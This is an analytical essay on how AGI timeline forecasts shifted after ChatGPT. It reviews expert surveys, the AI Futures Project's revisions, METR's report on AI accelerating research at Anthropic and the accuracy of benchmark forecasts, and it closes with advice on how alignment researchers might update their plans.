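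Experts' AGI dates don't show a continued shift either. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the panel's April and May 2026 wave, the median AGI date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

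Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists first estimated the chance of that, with a median answer of 80%, and then gave the year they expected if it happened. Someone who gave the experts' median answers to both questions would put the chance of AGI at only 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057.

The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, whereas HLMI covers every task, so the panel was forecasting an easier milestone in that respect. Its experts still chose a later date than 2047, the date researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This doesn't prove that opinion moved towards later dates, because the two groups are different and waiting for most of a panel to agree could add some years. But it makes a large shift towards earlier dates unlikely.

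Superforecasters may have moved more than experts. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026, it was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions changed between the two surveys, but both groups answered the same question within each survey, so the change in the gap is more reliable than the change in the dates. The superforecasters' shift could have happened at any time in the three and a half years between the surveys, so it may not have come after 2023.

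In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel predicted AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

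New members can't explain this increase, but it is an increase in AI's expected impact, and a panelist could expect AI to matter more in 2040 without expecting AGI any sooner. Panelists also had nine months of news between their two answers. The result fits a modest response to recent progress better than a long-delayed reaction to 2023.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, had a median forecast for AGI of 2027 starting in 2022. It had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario used 2027, the single year he thought most likely.

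In August 2025, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median again, to the end of 2029. Some of this lengthening would have happened simply because AGI had not yet arrived. If in 2022 he had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by early 2025, its failure to arrive by then would have moved his median to the 60th percentile of his original forecast. Events had also been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

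Kokotajlo held the 2027 date both before and after ChatGPT's release, so his later shift to longer timelines isn't evidence that he had overreacted to it. The shift reversed a more general confidence in fast progress that he already had before ChatGPT.

The project then changed the milestone it emphasised, so comparing its dates over time requires care. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough at AI research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project now defines AGI as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

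| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | end of 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | mid-2030 |
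| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters | SAR | during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) presents the revisions of April 2026. The project relied heavily on the "time horizon" measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

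Both changes drew on new evidence, including results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves around six months if each doubling takes four months. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the remaining wait by over a quarter. Together, the two changes could account for most of the year-and-a-half shift in his date, although the project's full model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

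Cotra (2026) describes the same surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she expected the best model to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous version. She distrusted the exact number, whose 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but already considered her forecast much too conservative.

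By August the forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that time horizons were a weak guide because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, which made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year.

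### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also moved in both directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress quite plausible that year, and it hadn't happened. He wrote on the Redwood Research blog that steady progress made the existing trend easier to trust, which was a reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033, but he didn't think this outweighed the disappointment. His revision was coherent, since part of his probability of early automation had depended on fast progress in 2025.

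Greenblatt later moved back towards expecting faster progress and identified a specific mistake in his earlier view. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. That part of his revision responded to what the models could do, and forecasters could hardly have made it with the information they had in 2023.

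His dates also moved without any news. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he compared his medians with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and corrected himself to slightly longer timelines. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection. Small changes from one quarter to the next are poor evidence of drift or reversal if a careful specialist's date can shift within a single conversation.

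### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

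Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

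The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident extra computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

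Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power, and researchers mainly improve the software. If software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.

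Better software in turn requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, so labor has to increase 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

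If faster researchers produce better AI, which makes them faster still, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra calculated that simply extending this pattern would bring superintelligence within a year.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that all of the project's forecasters now expected an SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. This puts the group's AGI median close to Kokotajlo's in 2022. Over the next four years, he moved his median later and then earlier again.

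The project calculated from METR's results that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. (Attributing 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives the same figure.) In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters could treat this surprise as an unlikely event within a sound model, or as a sign that the model was wrong. Suppose they had initially seen a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and had given the speed-up a 30% chance if it was and a 4% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, they should have raised that 10% to about 45%. They did look for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusions about which one explained the surprise.

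They also kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new evidence. In the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. When they also required only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because this ruled out many futures in which AI's contribution was growing fastest. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most left out the extra acceleration that further automation would bring.

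### Late repairs and new overreactions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of these revisions were overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written in November 2026, he points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who needed a major revision after METR's report must have made a mistake before it.

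That inference is too strong, since a real surprise can justify a large revision. METR also had data on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone without that data could reasonably have seen a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. A company's estimate of its own progress also deserves somewhat less weight until outsiders have examined it.

But he is probably right about part of the revision. In April, the project's forecasters wrote that researchers at AI companies expected automation sooner than the forecasters did, and that they gave those researchers' views little weight. By November, the researchers looked closer to the truth. Together with Greenblatt's and Cotra's errors earlier in the year, this suggests that several specialists were slow to recognise how fast progress had become. They were slow to respond to the evidence of 2026, though, rather than to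 ChatGPT. Kokotajlo had expected AGI by 2027 before most people had used a chatbot, so his November revision can't have been a delayed reaction to ChatGPT.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also warns of the opposite error, saying that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely than not. If he means 45% and they mean 55%, their odds differ by a factor of only 1.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

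Anyone who relies on the 1.7 figure alone is most at risk of overreacting. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI's own contribution was a speed-up of about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range and not very surprising. The project's other extrapolations reduce this risk somewhat. One used employees' reports of their own productivity and gave mid-2028, and another used the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and gave late 2027. But they still depend heavily on one company, and employees may overstate how much AI helps them.

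People can also overreact by moving their forecasts for every milestone equally. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on timelines, sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). That acceleration depends on whether better AI adds enough research effort to outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Someone who moves the dates for automated research and superintelligence earlier by the same amount has probably moved the superintelligence date too far.

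The November forecasts could move later again in 2027 even if the forecasters read METR's evidence correctly. The project's dates assume that companies and governments don't substantially slow development, though both the project and Mowshowitz want them to slow it. A slowdown would make the dates later, so the change wouldn't necessarily be a reversal.

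## How have the forecasts fared against events?

Most forecasts made before ChatGPT underestimated language models, and many made since have still underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics, and AI companies' revenue. The main exceptions are the AI 2027 scenario and some well-known public predictions, which expected faster progress than has occurred. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic growth by now have been right.

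To see whether people corrected their forecasts enough in response to ChatGPT, we need the forecasts they made after its release. An earlier forecast that proved too slow shows only that they had something to correct.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The 2016 survey of AI researchers held up well at first. In it, 352 researchers estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers in 2023 with the help of judges. By his count, the median dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been confident it would do by then. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that it did.

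Planned Obsolescence reports that progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

Researchers' answers to the same questions in summer 2022 were much worse. Alexander judged that AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all before the median forecast date. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance each of happening that early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that was 2027.

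Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do. Alexander therefore looked separately at five tasks that ChatGPT was the first AI to manage, within four months of the survey closing. The median forecasts for when AI would manage these tasks had ranged from four to ten years.

He suspects that many researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Between the two surveys, the median date for a typical task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. If AI first manages a task in 2022 or 2023, someone who always says "about six years" would be roughly right in 2016 but years too late if asked again in 2022. So the success of the 2016 survey may have been partly luck.

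The forecasting record also looks less balanced now than it did in 2023. The median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI reached that standard by 2026, at least 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

Forecasts of test scores were also too low, as in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament underestimated progress on those two tests and on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Steinhardt, however, thought the tournament's machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU. His own mid-2022 forecasts were close to the actual results,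 so at least one researcher had caught up with the pace of progress before ChatGPT appeared.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI later reviewed the results. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. If people with such early dates had overreacted to the excitement since ChatGPT, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

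On the whole, the forecasts did not overestimate AI progress. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It was 13 percentage points too low for everyday computer tasks and 20 points too low for cybersecurity competitions. The only overestimate on a benchmark was 7 points, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software.

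The respondents' reasons suggest that some errors had little to do with AI's abilities. Several expected companies to withhold high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training models specifically for the test and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI's reviewer found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores didn't end up nearer 90%.

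Revenue was the largest surprise. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth multiples of up to three. Tripling the correct starting figure would have raised the forecast to only $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap.

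Forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They were also unsure whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. Their average Brier score, calculated as in the Good Judgment Project, was 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but in giving the last only 30%, they clearly underestimated how far models could help a novice.

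### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel draws on a wider range of opinion, and its forecasts of benchmark scores were less accurate. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI timelines for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared his and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

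At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of that year. So people could get this question right from public evidence, and the panel's forecasts were lower because of how its members read that evidence. Some panel members seem to have kept expecting slow progress for nearly three years after ChatGPT.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, went out of date even faster. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in what AI could do was smaller than it looked.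 Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute told members that the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October.

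Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thought he might have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

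Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though it was bound to be wrong whichever trend held. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. In the early stages, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Anyone who makes this mistake will expect too little from a model that has just started to score above zero.

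### A forecast of 2054 and a proof in 2026

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the fourth survey led by Katja Grace. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted the proof. In September, OpenAI had released a solution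 to another of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the long-standing problems that mathematicians resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The expert panel disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

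We can estimate how much an early result should surprise a forecaster from their median date, but only by assuming how likely they thought the result was in each year. If the researchers thought a solution had the same chance of arriving every year, their median of 2054 implies about a 5% chance of it arriving by November 2026. On the same assumption, the panel's optimists gave it about 14% and its pessimists about 3%. An event with a 5% chance is a serious surprise, but even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally see one.

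The evidence that forecasts were too slow is also slightly weaker than it looks, because events by 2026 could show that a forecast of 2054 was too slow, but not that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives a median wait of 30 years for each of a hundred unrelated problems, four or five should be solved within two years. A critic who looked only at those would find the panel too slow on every one. The same bias affects the 2016 forecast for theorems. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid it, because the score can turn out higher or lower than the forecast.

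The discount is small in this case. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the researchers had misjudged AI's progress in mathematics as a whole. They did so after having two years to take in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than most people forecast, and events have lagged behind its scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, with more data and some changes to the method, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%.

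The results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. The forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, well below the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning.

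Some of its predictions about politics also look wrong. In the scenario, China has merged its main AI projects under state direction by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this in August.

A score of 70% to 90% is good for a scenario that many readers thought absurd. Its writers also meant it to show the single most likely course of events, which came sooner than their median forecast. The lag may have narrowed since then. Lifland and colleagues say that, if METR is right about how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, that speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026.

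Other people also expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought it plausible that by August a model would complete eight-hour tasks half the time. That didn't happen, although progress did speed up, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

Predictions by famous people have a worse record. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five as settled, four of them failures. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth failure was Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that an AI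 would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's Gemini did with 35 points out of 42.

The early dates for "weak AGI" on Metaculus are harder to judge. In spring 2023 the median forecast was January 2026. To settle the question, a single system has to pass all four of its tests, and Alexander adds that it must be able to explain its choices to the judges. AI companies have little reason to put a leading model through all of this, so the date depended on when someone would run the tests as well as on when a model could pass them. Missing it by a year or two would therefore not be good evidence that forecasters had overreacted to ChatGPT.

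Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have been accurate so far. Todd and most of the other forecasters he reviewed expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Some of AI Digest's respondents predicted that job losses would cause a surge of public concern in 2025, but that surge did not happen.

The table shows the forecasts with the clearest outcomes. A forecast is "too slow" if AI did better, or arrived earlier, than the median.

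| Forecast made | Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | High-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | by 2026 | Too slow |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Too slow |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
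| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | High-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 | Too slow |
| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | Theorems worthy of a top journal | 2037 | by 2026 | Too slow |
| *30 November 2022* | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | | | | |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% | Right |
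| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Right |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Everyday computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 73% | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybersecurity competitions, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
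| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Americans most worried about technology, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 (scenario, not a median) | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 (scenario, not a median) | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion | Too slow |
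| Late 2025 | Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% within weeks | Too slow |
| Spring 2026 | Expert panel | METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Nearly reached in May |

More of the forecasts made since ChatGPT have been too slow than too fast. We would see the opposite if most people had overreacted to the chatbots by expecting too much from the next few years of models. But many of the later misses were due to later events. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the growth in revenue in 2025 were both surprises that a forecaster could have missed even with a perfect understanding of ChatGPT.

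The rows also aren't independent. The same models set the records on most of these tests, so one year of fast progress can make a dozen forecasts look too slow.

### Who chose the questions and who graded them

Todd and AI Forecast Ledger reach almost opposite conclusions about AI leaders, mainly because they select and grade predictions differently. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to notice a prediction because it is extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete failure. Todd compares forecasts with the speed of progress, so a leader whose forecast was off by a few months does well. But he chose which forecasts to review, and several were his own.

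Benchmarks have a different bias. A test is useful to AI researchers only if current models do badly on it, so new tests usually start with low scores. FrontierMath's best score was 2% until late 2024. It could hardly fall from there, so if a forecast of little change was wrong, it was going to be too low. Measures of politics or public opinion don't start so close to their minimum, and AI Digest's respondents made their largest overestimate on public concern.

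About half of the questions in AI Digest's survey were about benchmarks related to automating AI research, because the survey was designed to test a view of the future in which such automation comes first. A survey about robots, hospitals or building sites might have given a different impression of whether forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

Judges have to interpret the results as well. Alexander's tables are inconsistent on two tasks, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video. His table for the 2016 survey lists both as achieved by AI, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. They are among the six tasks for which he judged the 2016 researchers' forecasts too slow, so the even balance he reported depends on them.

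The answers to the questions on dangerous abilities depended on how OpenAI rated its own models. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from its list of risks, which left AI Digest's question about persuasion without an answer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a scenario that they had helped to write. They published their data and reported many failures, but they had to make choices that affected the result. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged across categories of prediction, 75% when they averaged across individual predictions, and 84% when they took the median of individual predictions. The score for time horizons ranged from 66% to 104% of the expected pace because the graph they had originally shared contained an error. In August, Lifland and colleagues also left out old predictions such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included the poor score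 for SWE-bench Verified. Leaving these out may account for part of the improvement since February.

### Why an early benchmark does not settle an AGI date

A forecaster can be right about benchmarks and wrong about AGI, because forecasting AGI also requires judging what the benchmarks measure. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the two groups' benchmark forecasts were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of results therefore provided almost no evidence about which group was right about HLMI.

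Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, much of their disagreement is over how much a high benchmark score tells us about progress towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If so, another record score won't bring their forecasts closer together.

Skeptics of the benchmarks point out that the tasks are unusually tidy. RE-Bench gives a model a clear goal and quick feedback, whereas a real AI research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. AI companies had hoped that training models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would also improve them at work that is hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how that hope faded during 2025, as new models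 improved greatly at mathematics, logic and code but much less elsewhere.

This objection applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof in Lean is about as easy to check as any intellectual work. Someone who thinks that checkable tasks are a special case might have given an early proof nearly the same chance whether HLMI was ten years away or fifty. Her likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the proof should hardly change her date for HLMI. Someone who thinks that solving deep problems takes the same general ability as most skilled work should use a much higher ratio, which gives her a strong reason to bring her date forward. Both would have to admit that they had misjudged AI's progress in mathematics.

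A similar argument applies to METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of that evidence but denies that it shows how soon AI will outdo top experts in every field. People who forecast later dates have long argued that progress outside AI research will depend on collecting data in each new field, which may be slow even if AI research is fast. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

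Revenue is the best evidence against the doubters' view, because customers don't pay for test scores. They have spent far more on AI than either optimists or pessimists expected, which is hard to explain if the models are good only at tidy problems. Even so, $100 billion a year is roughly a third of 1% of US economic output. AI companies can earn that much by speeding up a few kinds of office work, while HLMI would have to do all the others too.

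## How should alignment researchers update?

Alignment researchers should revise their forecasts as soon as the evidence warrants it, but they should change their plans only when a revision is large enough to make a different plan better. They can judge when that is the case more reliably if they have already written down their probabilities and how particular results would change them.

### When a new forecast should change a plan

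Suppose a researcher is choosing between two research programmes. The quick one would give useful results within a year but little after that. The slow one would take five years and be worth three times as much, but only if she finished it before AGI arrived. If she is sure to finish the quick one in time, she should choose the slow one as long as she thinks AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving within five years. The slow programme's expected value is 1.8 times the quick one's if she puts that chance at 40%, and 1.2 times if she puts it at 60%. A revision from 40% to 60% is nearly twice the size of a superforecaster's average revision, but it should not change her choice, whereas a revision to 70% should.

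She can only guess at the numbers used to calculate this threshold. If the slow programme would be worth just twice as much, the threshold is 50%, and the same revision should change her choice. But she can still use a rough threshold to judge which revisions could change her choice.

A researcher can usually return to a project she has dropped, but she may not be able to return to a doctoral programme she has left or rebuild a team she has closed. A public warning that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year is also hard to take back. Before taking a step that is hard to reverse, she should want a wider margin in favour of it, and she should wait if informative evidence is due soon. People may be inclined to act too soon. In Massey and Wu's experiments, participants who gave probabilities mostly revised them too little, while those who had to choose one colour or the other switched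 too often.

### Keeping a dated record

A useful record of a researcher's forecasts gives the date of each forecast, her probability that a defined milestone will arrive by each of several fixed years, such as 2028, 2031 and 2040, and a sentence or two of reasons. Updating it takes perhaps an hour a few times a year. A median date alone can't show whether her revisions were coherent.

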